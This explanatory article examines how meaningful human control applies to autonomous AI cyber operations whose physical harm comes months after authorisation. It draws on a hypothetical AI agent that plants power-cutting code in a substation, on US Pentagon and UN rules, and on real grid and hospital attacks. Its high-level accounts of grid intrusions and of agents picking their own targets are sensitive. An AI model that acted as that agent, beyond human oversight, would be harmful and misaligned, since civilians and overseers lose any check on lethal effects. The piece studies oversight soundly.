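# Human control over AI cyber operations that cause delayed physical harm

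## Why does delayed harm make human control hard to place?

In international law and arms diplomacy, the core demand for human control over weapons is called meaningful human control. It requires that people, not machines, make the judgements that matter in a use of force, with enough knowledge and power to make those judgements count. Diplomats and lawyers developed the idea for drones, missiles and sentry guns, which do their damage seconds or minutes after launch. Cyber operations, which act on an adversary's computers and networks, can run far more slowly. A state may approve one in spring, the code may take effect in summer, and people may die weeks later because a hospital lost power.

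Software that acts on its own puts more distance between the person and the result. An autonomous cyber capability is software that carries out tasks through networks towards a set goal without a person directing it in real time. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, treat autonomy as a property of particular functions, so one system can be highly autonomous at one task and not at all at another. Their example is Stuxnet, a worm that came to light in 2010 inside an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It needed human help to get into the plant's computers, but once inside it manipulated data without real-time instructions from its makers.

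### The substation example

In a hypothetical case, States A and B are in an armed conflict. In March, State A authorises an AI agent to cut the power to an air-defence command post in State B. The post gets its power from a substation that also serves 500,000 people and a hospital with 40 patients on ventilators. The agent gains access and places code in April. The trigger, which is the command, date or condition that makes code already in a system take effect, comes in June. The power stays off for four days, and civilians die over the following weeks.

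Lawyers would call those deaths indirect effects, meaning harm that reaches people through intermediate steps. Nobody in State A targeted the hospital. The effect on the people who lost power was the same whether a person sent the command in June or the code had contained the trigger date since April.

A missile strike on the same post would keep choice, release and death close together, though possibly without anyone looking at the target. Merel Ekelhof, a scholar who interviewed military practitioners about targeting, described a routine mission in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), published on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). An F-16 pilot flies at night, through cloud and heavy rain, to bomb a military compound. Staff at headquarters have already vetted the target and supplied the coordinates, a recommended weapon, an estimate of civilian harm and the weather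 forecast. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot never sees the compound or carries out a legal analysis. Similarly, a pilot who fires on an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, relying only on information, and Just Security's *Defining Meaningful Human Control* still counts that as meaningful control.

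The missile strike's advantage over the substation example is that the information is fresh, not that somebody stands nearer. The estimate of civilian harm concerns a particular compound on a particular night, and the missile lands before the facts have had much time to change. In the substation example, two to four months pass between State A's authorisation and the outage. Most of the 40 ventilator patients present in March will not be there in June, and the command post may have moved or acquired a generator. After the trigger, the harm keeps developing for weeks in wards and households that nobody in State A is watching. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, raises the concern that autonomy puts distance "in time, space and understanding" between a decision to use force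 and its consequences. Militaries have long dealt with distance in space, but the substation example also adds a great deal of distance in time and understanding.

A control point is a moment in an operation when a human decision could change the outcome. A missile strike has several, most of them before release. The substation example has seven, spread from before March until after power is restored.

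| Control point | In the substation example |
|---|---|
| 1. Design and legal review | Before March, developers build the agent and lawyers examine whether State A could use it lawfully |
| 2. Authorisation | In March, State A approves the operation against the command post |
| 3. Gaining access | In April, the agent gets into the substation's systems |
| 4. Placing the code | Also in April, the agent leaves behind the code that will cut the power |
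| 5. Trigger | In June, a command, date or condition sets the code off |
| 6. Spread of effects | The outage reaches the post, the 500,000 people and the hospital |
| 7. Repair | Power returns after four days; the deaths go on for weeks |

A person can do more good at some of these seven points than at others. But the debate about weapons tends to focus on one decisive moment and one operator, and a list of seven points counts against that. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* opens with a fictional strike that kills six noncombatants, after which the public argues only about the operator. The essay objects that this leaves out the weapon's designers and the campaign planner who brought it into that environment.

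### What the law of armed conflict requires

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a conflict fight. Most of its targeting rules apply to attacks, which it defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Lawyers disagree about whether a slow cyber operation counts as an attack and, if so, when it becomes one. The rule of distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality bans an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

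An object is a military objective only if striking it offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and a duty to cancel an attack presupposes that someone can still cancel it. A planner in March can judge whether a command post is a military objective then, but whether it will still be one when the harm occurs in June depends on facts that nobody has yet.

### Where the demand for meaningful human control came from

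The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" comes from the British NGO Article 36. In 2013 the British government was assuring parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. But its Ministry of Defence had published a doctrine note that called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and said this could be entirely legal.

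Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied to both statements. The ministry had treated proportionality as a problem that a machine would find difficult to solve. Article 36 answered that no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, so a person has to make a moral judgement and answer for it. The NGO did not think it was enough for a person to set a mission's parameters. It wanted a positive human action to start each attack, accountability for the outcome, and adequate information beforehand. The operator and planners should know the target area, the reason for choosing the object, and the "immediate and longer-term weapon effects". By that standard, a planner in the substation example who knew the command post's wiring but nothing about the hospital would not have enough information for meaningful control.

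The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people had begun to leave off its ending, "over individual attacks", which left open whether they meant control over weapons, over certain functions of weapons, or over attacks. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and many could support human control because nobody had defined it, which states still have not done. In November 2026, opposition from the United States and Russia kept the convention's members from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

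### Three accounts of control

Scholars have filled the gap in different ways. The differences are modest for a bomb dropped on a compound but matter much more for the substation, because there each account identifies different people.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, stay closest to the original phrase. They ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with the potential to intervene, and accountability. Institutions should secure these before, during and after the use of force. Above all, they argue that a person must apply legal judgement to every attack at the tactical level, the lowest level at which the law requires it, and that a higher commander's approval of the wider operation cannot replace that judgement. They fear that autonomy will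 broaden the meaning of "attack" until a single approval covers a whole campaign.

On this view, human control weakens the longer a weapon operates. Article 36's *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), which Moyes prepared for the same UN meeting, gives the reasons: people and objects enter or leave the area, the commander's intent may change, and the information behind the decision goes out of date. A weapon that runs for a long time may therefore need somebody who can stop it.

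By this standard, the March authorisation of the substation operation looks weak on its own, although it does concern one specific target. By June the facts that bear on proportionality are months old, and Roff and Moyes would presumably want someone to review the decision, or at least to have the power to call the operation off. They do not settle how recent that review must be, writing that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm at stake. They also concede that nobody has fixed how long a single attack may last. This is a problem here, because a state could present everything from March to June as one attack that needs only one judgement at the start.

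Ekelhof starts from military practice instead. If control depends on what the person who releases the weapon knows and judges, then her F-16 pilot arguably lacks it, and so do a great many crews on ordinary missions. She concludes that control lies with the military organisation rather than with that person. It is spread across those who set objectives, approve targets, estimate civilian harm and choose weapons, often with no direct causal link to the moment of release. In a later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Roff has since moved some way towards this view. Writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she describes human control broadly, as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

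Distributed control suits the substation example well, since different people will staff its seven control points. But Ekelhof's chain of people ends with a newly briefed pilot who has current information about the target, while State A's chain could end in April, leaving months before the harm in which no one exercises control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, object to a related position, which they attribute to the Dutch government, that commanders exercise control at the planning stage. They find it too permissive because it leaves the weapon unrestrained after deployment, which troubles them most where civilians are present. Liivoja and Väljataga are less concerned about distance, and think attention should shift towards states, commanders and developers who are far from the moment of deployment but better placed to foresee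 what the software will do. That seems right about the software, but it is much less obvious that a developer is well placed to foresee the state of a hospital in June.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) draw on the idea from moral philosophy that a person is responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They treat the machine as part of that process and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

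The condition called tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would have been different if those facts had been different. A good record does not show that a system meets this condition. For example, one image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it did so by looking for snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

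Tracing, their other condition, requires that somebody involved in the system's design or use be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The familiar example is the drunk driver, who could not choose well at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink.

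Neither tracking nor tracing requires a human decision close in time to the harm. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist on such a decision for each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject this as a general requirement and hold that humans can keep control across distance and time. On their account, what matters about the substation operation is how the trigger works. Code set to run on a fixed date can't respond to anything that happens after April. If State B had closed the command post in May, the power would still have gone off in June, so the operation would fail the tracking test. Tracing depends on whether anyone in March understood that the command post and the ventilators relied on the same substation. The developers may have known the agent's limits but thought the consequences were the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders overrated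 the agent. In that case, nobody would meet the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this kind of gap for weapons in general.

On their account, a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions. If State A foresaw the deaths, judged them excessive and went ahead anyway, the operation could be a crime and still be under meaningful human control.

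### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses a simpler vocabulary. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the specific action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the system pursues goals people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

These three arrangements match the three most automated steps on a five-step scale that Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. On the other two steps, a person selects the target, either unaided or from a program's suggestions, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would make those the default. They would accept supervision with a veto for defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, and they consider the out-of-the-loop arrangement incompatible with meaningful human control. Attacks on fixed targets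 that planners have mapped in advance could go ahead if a person approves them beforehand. A substation is such a target, but they also treat loitering, where a weapon waits in an area before it strikes, as a strong reason for more human control, and code that sits in a substation from April to June does something very similar.

The loop terms describe a person's relation to one action at a time, so a single operation can fall under all of them. The agent might enter the substation in April without anyone approving its steps and still need a human command for the trigger in June. Approval is also little evidence of what the person knew. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone can be present and able to act, yet lack the information or options needed for meaningful control. An officer who approves the outage when asked in June is in the loop, but may never have heard of the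 hospital.

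## Do the human-control rules written for weapons cover cyber operations?

If State A were the United States, its main policy on autonomy in weapons would not apply to the substation operation. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, explicitly exempts cyber capabilities. The other text that might apply, which governments have been drafting at the UN since 2024, neither mentions nor excludes cyber operations, but most of its safeguards are written for machines that move through physical space.

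### The American exemption

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". Under its definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may track the target, guide the weapon and choose when to fire.

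In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen wrote that no Pentagon policy required a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision to fire. He was correcting an army colonel and a four-star general who had both claimed otherwise. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons relies on design standards and senior review instead. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or get new input from an operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off. Outside a few categories, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. When Allen wrote, nobody in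 the department had yet tried to get a weapon through that review.

The directive exempts cyber tools from all of these rules. Its list of exemptions covers "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines and unexploded ordnance. The directive expressly covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, so it can apply to a weapon that disables electronics with microwaves, but it does not apply to code that disables the same electronics.

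Mines are also on that list. The code in the substation is more like a mine than a bomb from an F-16, because somebody leaves it in place and goes away, and a date or condition may set it off later. The directive gives no reason for any of its exemptions, so they are not evidence of a view about delay. But they mean that its rule about time frames does not cover two of the weapons that can wait the longest. Mines have their own treaty law, including a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but code that waits in a network has nothing comparable.

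The reasons given for the cyber exemption come from sources other than the directive. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive*, a news report on the 2012 version, linked it to the Pentagon's wish to respond to computer threats in real time and to its shortage of specialists who could run operations by hand. The exemption gave military programmers more room to automate. A Pentagon programme called Plan X was then asking bidders how planners could mark actions for a system to carry out "without operator monitoring", and how a mission's logic could keep running after communications failed. Nextgov also noted that the exemption could let mistakes go unchecked. Allen's commentary gives another reason for the exemption, which is that dozens of militaries already used cyber weapons and missile defences, and such use was broadly accepted.

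Speed is a good reason to automate network defence, where no person could approve each blocked connection, but a poor one in the substation example, where State A has months. The shortage of specialists explains why people can't carry out every step, but not why a commander can't review the result before the power goes off. Lost communications are a real difficulty for hidden code, but they also remove the chance to call it off. The comparison with missile defence is limited because the directive lets supervised defensive systems skip the senior review but still holds them to the standard of human judgement, whereas it exempts cyber tools from both. The cyber weapons of 2022 also differed from today's AI agents.

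Ending the exemption would have a limited effect. If planners selected the target in March, the substation operation would probably count as semi-autonomous, even if the software triggered the attack by itself, because a semi-autonomous weapon may control timing. It would then not need senior review. The rule about time frames would still help, because developers would have to build code that stops or requests instructions when events no longer fit the commander's intent.

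### Testing cyber weapons

American cyber weapons have their own rules, but these concern testing. The Department of War's (the Pentagon's) *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), Instruction 3600.03, took effect on 15 July 2026. It covers tools for military cyber operations, "including cyber weapons", but not the National Security Agency's tools for signals intelligence.

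Its scope closely matches the substation example. It covers any code that uses decision logic, including artificial intelligence and machine learning, to cause an attack effect. Those effects may be "immediate or latent", and they include manipulation of a system that leads to denial of service in the physical world. So the Pentagon expects some of its cyber tools to have delayed effects, and it wants them tested with that in mind.

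The instruction excludes unmodified, publicly available software, as well as tactics that rely on functions already present in the target's systems. Both exclusions could matter a good deal. For example, an intruder can black out a district by using the operators' own control software to open the circuit breakers. Testers would have to examine an agent that learned to do this, but arguably not the technique itself.

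The instruction lists about two dozen things to test for everything in its scope. One is collateral damage, an estimate of the unintended harm or disruption a tool might cause to systems, people or organisations other than the target, including civilian infrastructure. That could cover a hospital. But testers mostly examine the tool, and the danger to the 40 ventilator patients comes from where State A uses it. On a test range, testers can learn that the code opens breakers and that the repair takes days. They would need a model of that particular town to learn about the ventilators.

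The instruction also calls for a test of command and control on every category of tool and in every kind of network. For the substation code, a sensible test would establish whether operators can still reach it after April and whether it responds to their commands. A good result would show that a commander could stop the outage, but it would not require any commander to consider doing so. The instruction also covers "co-optability", meaning how easily someone else could take over the tool and reuse it. That risk grows the longer the code stays on someone else's equipment.

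Before finalising a test plan, officials must also formally assess hazards, including how the tool might interact with critical infrastructure and with "high-consequence systems" such as nuclear command and control and the power systems that support it. They use the results to set boundaries for the tests. The assessment therefore appears to be meant mainly to prevent accidental damage during a trial, rather than to protect a hospital in State B.

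The closest thing to a duty to check again after testing is a requirement to report changes. Developers and testers must tell the responsible office when a tool or its target environment changes, then recommend whether to retest the tool. If State B had rewired its substation in May, an American team that noticed would have had to report it. But the team would express its recommendation in terms of risk to the mission, and a retest would not by itself stop a trigger already in place.

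In an emergency, a combatant commander, the senior officer responsible for operations in one region or field, may waive some of the tests but never all of them. If the operation falls under the authority of US Cyber Command, Cyber Command's commander must agree. The request form allows a waiver of unlimited length, subject to that commander's decision. Staff must still complete the missing tests and report any unintended consequences in an annual summary. An American unit could therefore cut the power before finishing its assessment of collateral damage. It would still have to weigh the expected civilian harm under international humanitarian law, which no waiver can suspend.

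The instruction does not require a person to exercise judgement when a cyber weapon is about to take effect. It aims to give commanders measurable confidence that a tool performs as designed, and its list of references does not include Directive 3000.09. American software that selects its own targets therefore has to pass tests, but it does not have to meet the standard of human judgement that applies to an American drone with the same ability.

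### What states agreed at the UN

The UN talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Between 2024 and 2026 the group met for 30 days to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The 18 December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon and other technology. The combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target while no human operator steps in. A system still counts if a person has set the target's parameters or if people use it only to damage objects.

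The December text would prohibit using such systems where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in attack as humanitarian law requires. Otherwise, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It does not use the word "meaningful". During the group's last session, two organisations held a side event about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", listed on the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

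The draft attaches practical measures to that phrase:

- A responsible chain of command operates the system, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention.
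- People can deactivate the system in a timely manner, and/or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The system operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

On 3 September 2026, in the last week of talks, the chair removed a paragraph on making and acquiring systems that nobody could use lawfully. According to an automatic transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations objected to "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day.

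Paragraph 25 of the report now depends on what a system "is capable of". According to a United Nations transcript, shortly before adoption the chair read out the understanding that, under this wording, neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria but did not adopt them.

The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A system stays within the characterisation if people name only a category and the system chooses which objects in it to strike. By implication, a system that can only strike what people have already picked out seems to fall outside it.

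### The UN wording inside a network

These rules cover cyber operations only if malware can be a weapon, and the December text doesn't define "weapon". There are decent arguments that malware can be one. The Pentagon already uses the term "cyber weapons", the text covers systems that damage objects without killing anyone, and the chair said that one part of paragraph 25 is based on a system's effects.

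The context suggests that the text does not cover cyber operations. The talks are held under a convention on conventional weapons, and the December draft opened with a bracketed phrase that would tie the characterisation to that convention's scope. UNODA's page also describes a field manual that UNIDIR prepared to help delegates apply the law, with scenarios for air, land and sea. A government that wanted to keep its cyber operations out of the text could plausibly argue that nobody had discussed including them.

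If malware does qualify, someone has to decide whether State A's agent and the code it leaves behind are one system or two. The agent can probably find and choose targets, so on the chair's reading the text would cover it even if planners had named the substation themselves. If they named only the command post and the agent worked out that the substation was the way to reach it, the agent chose the object that lost its function. But if the code can only open certain breakers on a certain date, it selects nothing and, taken alone, would fall outside the text. This is an odd result, because the code is what kills people. Treating the two as a "functionally integrated combination" avoids that result and seems the better reading, although the combination is rather loose when the agent finished its work in April and the payload runs in June.

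Capability is also harder to determine in software. A missile's ability to choose targets depends on sensors and programs that its maker has fixed. A general-purpose AI agent's abilities depend on the tools and permissions its operators give it for a particular job, and they may change with the next version of the model. Anyone applying paragraph 25 would have to examine the agent as a unit has equipped it.

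The control measures have a different problem, because a perimeter in a network limits where the code goes but not where it causes harm. For a drone over a battlefield, the perimeter is an area on a map, and civilians outside it are fairly safe from the drone. The nearest equivalent inside a network is a list of machines that the agent may touch. State A could write and enforce such a list, which would be worth doing, since code that spreads can switch off things that no planner considered. But the code could stay inside the substation's control system from April to June, and people in a hospital across town would still die when the power failed.

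Duration could mean several things here. The code waits for two months, opens the breakers in an instant and keeps the power off for four days, and the deaths continue for weeks. A commander could truthfully report that the operation lasted less than a second. Article 36 worried about long-running weapons because the facts behind a decision go out of date. On that reasoning, duration should be measured from when a person last checked the facts. The December text does not settle which period counts, so a state could pick whichever suits it.

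The number of engagements is even less useful to a planner. It gives a rough idea of the possible damage for missiles but almost no idea for software. One command to one substation presumably counts as one engagement, even though it cuts off power to 500,000 people. If every intrusion into a computer counted, the agent might have carried out hundreds of engagements in April without hurting anybody.

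Deactivation suits software better than a missile in flight. Developers can make the code delete itself if no command arrives by the end of June, or wait for a fresh order. But operators may avoid communicating with hidden code because the traffic could expose it, and the draft's "and/or" would let them rely on self-deactivation alone. After the trigger, switching the code off may not restore power, because engineers might have to repair equipment or reset it by hand. So "timely" deactivation has to happen before the outage, and it only helps if somebody is still watching the facts in May and has the authority to act on them.

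The rule against a system changing its own mission parameters would matter most for an AI agent, which works out its own intermediate steps. If an agent moved to a second substation because the first proved too hard, that might be a change of parameters or only a change of method. Delegations have not resolved such questions. At a preparatory meeting the week after the report was adopted, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed limits on this kind of modification among the points that still needed expert work.

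One provision, the ban on using systems whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, carries over easily to cyber operations because it concerns the harm and does not assume a machine in physical space. To comply, State A would have to know before the outage that the hospital depended on the substation, and would need some way to limit the consequences. But the ban covers only effects "in attack", so it applies to a slow cyber operation only if that operation counts as an attack.

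### Where governments and the ICRC stand

The report left the next step to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. The conference gave the experts a new two-year mandate and did not decide the legal status of any eventual instrument. Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not solve the outstanding issues, and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

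Russia and the United States had both welcomed the September report, but their opposition blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. At the preparatory meeting, Russia argued that humanitarian law already fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it had seen no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide on the form and method.

The American delegation praised the new characterisation and the paragraphs on "control and human judgment". It asked for more time, probably several years, to work out how existing law applies, and proposed that states exchange information about their own practice. These positions are compatible with a great deal of automation in cyber operations. Under Russia's position, State A could decide for itself that the March authorisation was sufficient control.

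Turkey came close to stating that conclusion. Its delegate joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, and said it should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Turkey also said that references to control do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that a system may carry out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier. Applied to the substation, this would allow one approval in March and no further human decision before the power failed in June, provided the agent kept to its instructions. However, Turkey was talking about weapons, and its delegate's examples were self-protection and navigation, which are very different from a trigger that waits for months.

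The ICRC wants a binding treaty and stricter limits. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), it urged states to keep the ban on unpredictable effects and the detailed measures on human control, and asked for two additions. One would outlaw autonomous weapons that target people. That ban would not protect the hospital patients, because the code in the substation responds to a date or a command and nobody aimed it at them.

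The other addition would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships, and rule out objects that are military targets only because of their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to ordinary service before the strike. A substation could lose its status as a target in the same way. It is a military objective, if at all, because a command post draws power from it. If State B moved the post in May, the substation would be serving only the town and the hospital by June.

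Of the proposals made in the UN talks, this one would do the most to address delay, because it rules out the targets whose status is most likely to change while the weapon waits. It would also rule out the whole substation operation if the text covers malware and the agent counts as autonomous. States that value such operations have a reason to resist it. An earlier draft contained a similar restriction, but it was removed before the group met in August.

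The ICRC has also begun to phrase its demand more broadly. On 24 November its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that people must keep control of the fighting whatever "weapon, technology or method of war" the parties use (*ICRC president*, 2026). That demand would cover the substation operation whether or not malware counts as a weapon, but it is a non-binding appeal to governments.

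## How do cyber operations injure or kill people, and how long does it take?

Malware can hurt people only through things they are near or depend on. It can make a machine fail and injure the workers beside it, cut off a town's electricity, water or heating, or leave a hospital unable to care for its patients. The best-documented attacks on power grids and factories are not known to have killed anyone. Most of the evidence about deaths comes from criminal attacks on hospitals and from unintended blackouts.

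In all of these cases, the attacker largely chooses how long to wait between breaking in and setting off the code, often months. How long it then takes for people to get hurt depends on things such as how long batteries last, the weather and how sick people already were.

### Damage to a machine

Cyber operations injure people most directly by attacking industrial equipment. The code changes the instructions in a controller, a small computer that opens valves or runs motors. The machine then overheats, breaks apart or releases something toxic, which can hurt people nearby within seconds or minutes. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges this way, apparently without injuring anyone.

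Industrial plants protect against such failures with safety controllers, which are separate computers that shut a process down when the pressure or temperature gets too high. In 2017, intruders attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware called Triton. It was designed to reprogram the controllers, but some controllers shut the plant down instead. The shutdown led engineers to discover the malware, and nobody was injured.

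If the Triton malware had succeeded in disabling a plant's safety controllers, that alone would not have hurt anyone. People would have been hurt only when a second fault occurred that the controllers would otherwise have stopped. The attackers could have caused that fault themselves or left it to an ordinary accident, which might have come the next day or a year later, at a time nobody chose.

An attacker can also time the damage with some care. In June 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed to have attacked Iranian steelworks and published a video in which workers leave the floor before a machine spills molten metal and starts a fire. One of the companies said it had prevented damage to its production lines. If the video shows what the group claimed, somebody probably watched the room and waited until it was empty, which code set to run on a fixed date can't do.

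### Loss of power, water or heating

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and used the control software to open circuit breakers at about 30 substations. They then damaged the devices that connected the substations to the control rooms, so crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand. Around 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for six months or more.

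In the second attack, on 17 December 2016, malware sent the commands itself. It opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv at a date and time written into its code, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. The malware also included a tool for disabling protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a surge of current can destroy it. Analysts at the security firm Dragos later argued that the attackers wanted Ukrainian crews to restore power without that protection. The tool failed, but if it had worked and the analysts are right, the worst damage would have come when crews restored power, and the outage could have lasted far longer.

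Nobody has linked any deaths to either of these outages, probably because crews could switch the power back on by hand within hours. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, intruders attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, but nobody lost power or heating. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson. The intruders had been in the heating plant's systems for a long time and had stolen operational information, but security software blocked their data-destroying program. At the farms, a partly automated attack damaged control equipment. The grid operator could no longer control the sites remotely, but they kept producing electricity.

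Attackers also hit a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people, though the attack became public only in August. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), they shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. The plant's staff reacted quickly and kept the heat on. They had no way of knowing how the attackers had got in, and investigators took more than three months to work out that it was through a private mobile network whose settings let any connected device communicate with any other. The Polish attacks came close to cutting off heating in winter, but because the heat stayed on, they provide no evidence of how many people die when it fails.

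A power outage can harm people in many ways, each with its own timing. Someone on a home ventilator or oxygen machine is in danger as soon as the battery runs out, which may take hours. Most hospitals have generators that start within seconds, so their patients are in danger if a generator fails or runs out of fuel. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes how the August 2003 blackout in New York City stopped lifts and the pumps that supply drinking water to buildings with more than six floors. People on dialysis usually need it several times a week, so a missed session becomes dangerous within days. Illness from unsafe water or spoiled food takes hours or days to appear.

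People also get hurt in blackouts when they run generators indoors and breathe carbon monoxide, or start fires with candles and improvised heaters. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, attribute four of the eight officially reported deaths to accidents of this kind. These deaths can happen on the first night, but they depend on what residents decide to do after the power fails, which a military planner would find very hard to predict.

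### Loss of medical capacity

A cyber operation can disable a hospital's computers without cutting its power. Staff then can't open patient records, see scans or receive laboratory results electronically. They switch to paper, cancel surgery and send ambulances elsewhere, so some patients wait longer or travel further for care.

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 published studies and 184 relevant Reddit posts. It lists 316 harms, defined broadly to include disruptions that put patients at risk, and identifies two groups in particular danger. For people with a stroke, cardiac arrest or serious injury, a delay of minutes to hours can decide the outcome. People with conditions such as cancer or diabetes depend on digital systems for continuing treatment and can decline quickly without it.

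In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted care across Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment to release them. WannaCry infected more than 80 NHS hospitals, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, and hospitals diverted ambulances and cancelled surgery. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found about 6% fewer admissions per day at infected hospitals but no difference in mortality. However, they counted only deaths in emergency departments, so they would have missed a patient who died at home a month after a cancelled operation. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of English hospitals, found a higher mortality index in 2017 among those that WannaCry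 affected. This is weak evidence that the attack raised mortality, because hospitals with outdated computers may differ in other ways that affect death rates.

NotPetya, which appeared the following month, looked like ransomware but destroyed data. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military intelligence, spread it through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Within hours it reached companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It also reached Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania. American prosecutors later said the group went about a week without the computer systems it used for cardiology, radiology and surgery, a disruption to patient care that a planner who had studied only Ukrainian networks would not have foreseen.

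### Deaths that investigators examined one by one

The death most often cited as the first from a cyberattack followed a ransomware attack that disabled 30 servers at Düsseldorf's university hospital in September 2020. According to *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, an entry in a legal database run by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre, staff noticed the attack on 10 September, and the next day the hospital could not accept a woman with an aortic aneurysm. The ambulance took her to Wuppertal, 32 kilometres away, where she died shortly after arriving.

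The ransom note was addressed to the university, so the criminals had apparently hit the hospital by mistake. When police told them they had hit a hospital, they supplied the decryption key and dropped their demand. Restoring the data still took nearly two weeks, during which the hospital ran at half its usual capacity or less. The hospital said it had fixed the software flaw as soon as a patch came out, so the criminals may have installed their program before then and left it there for months.

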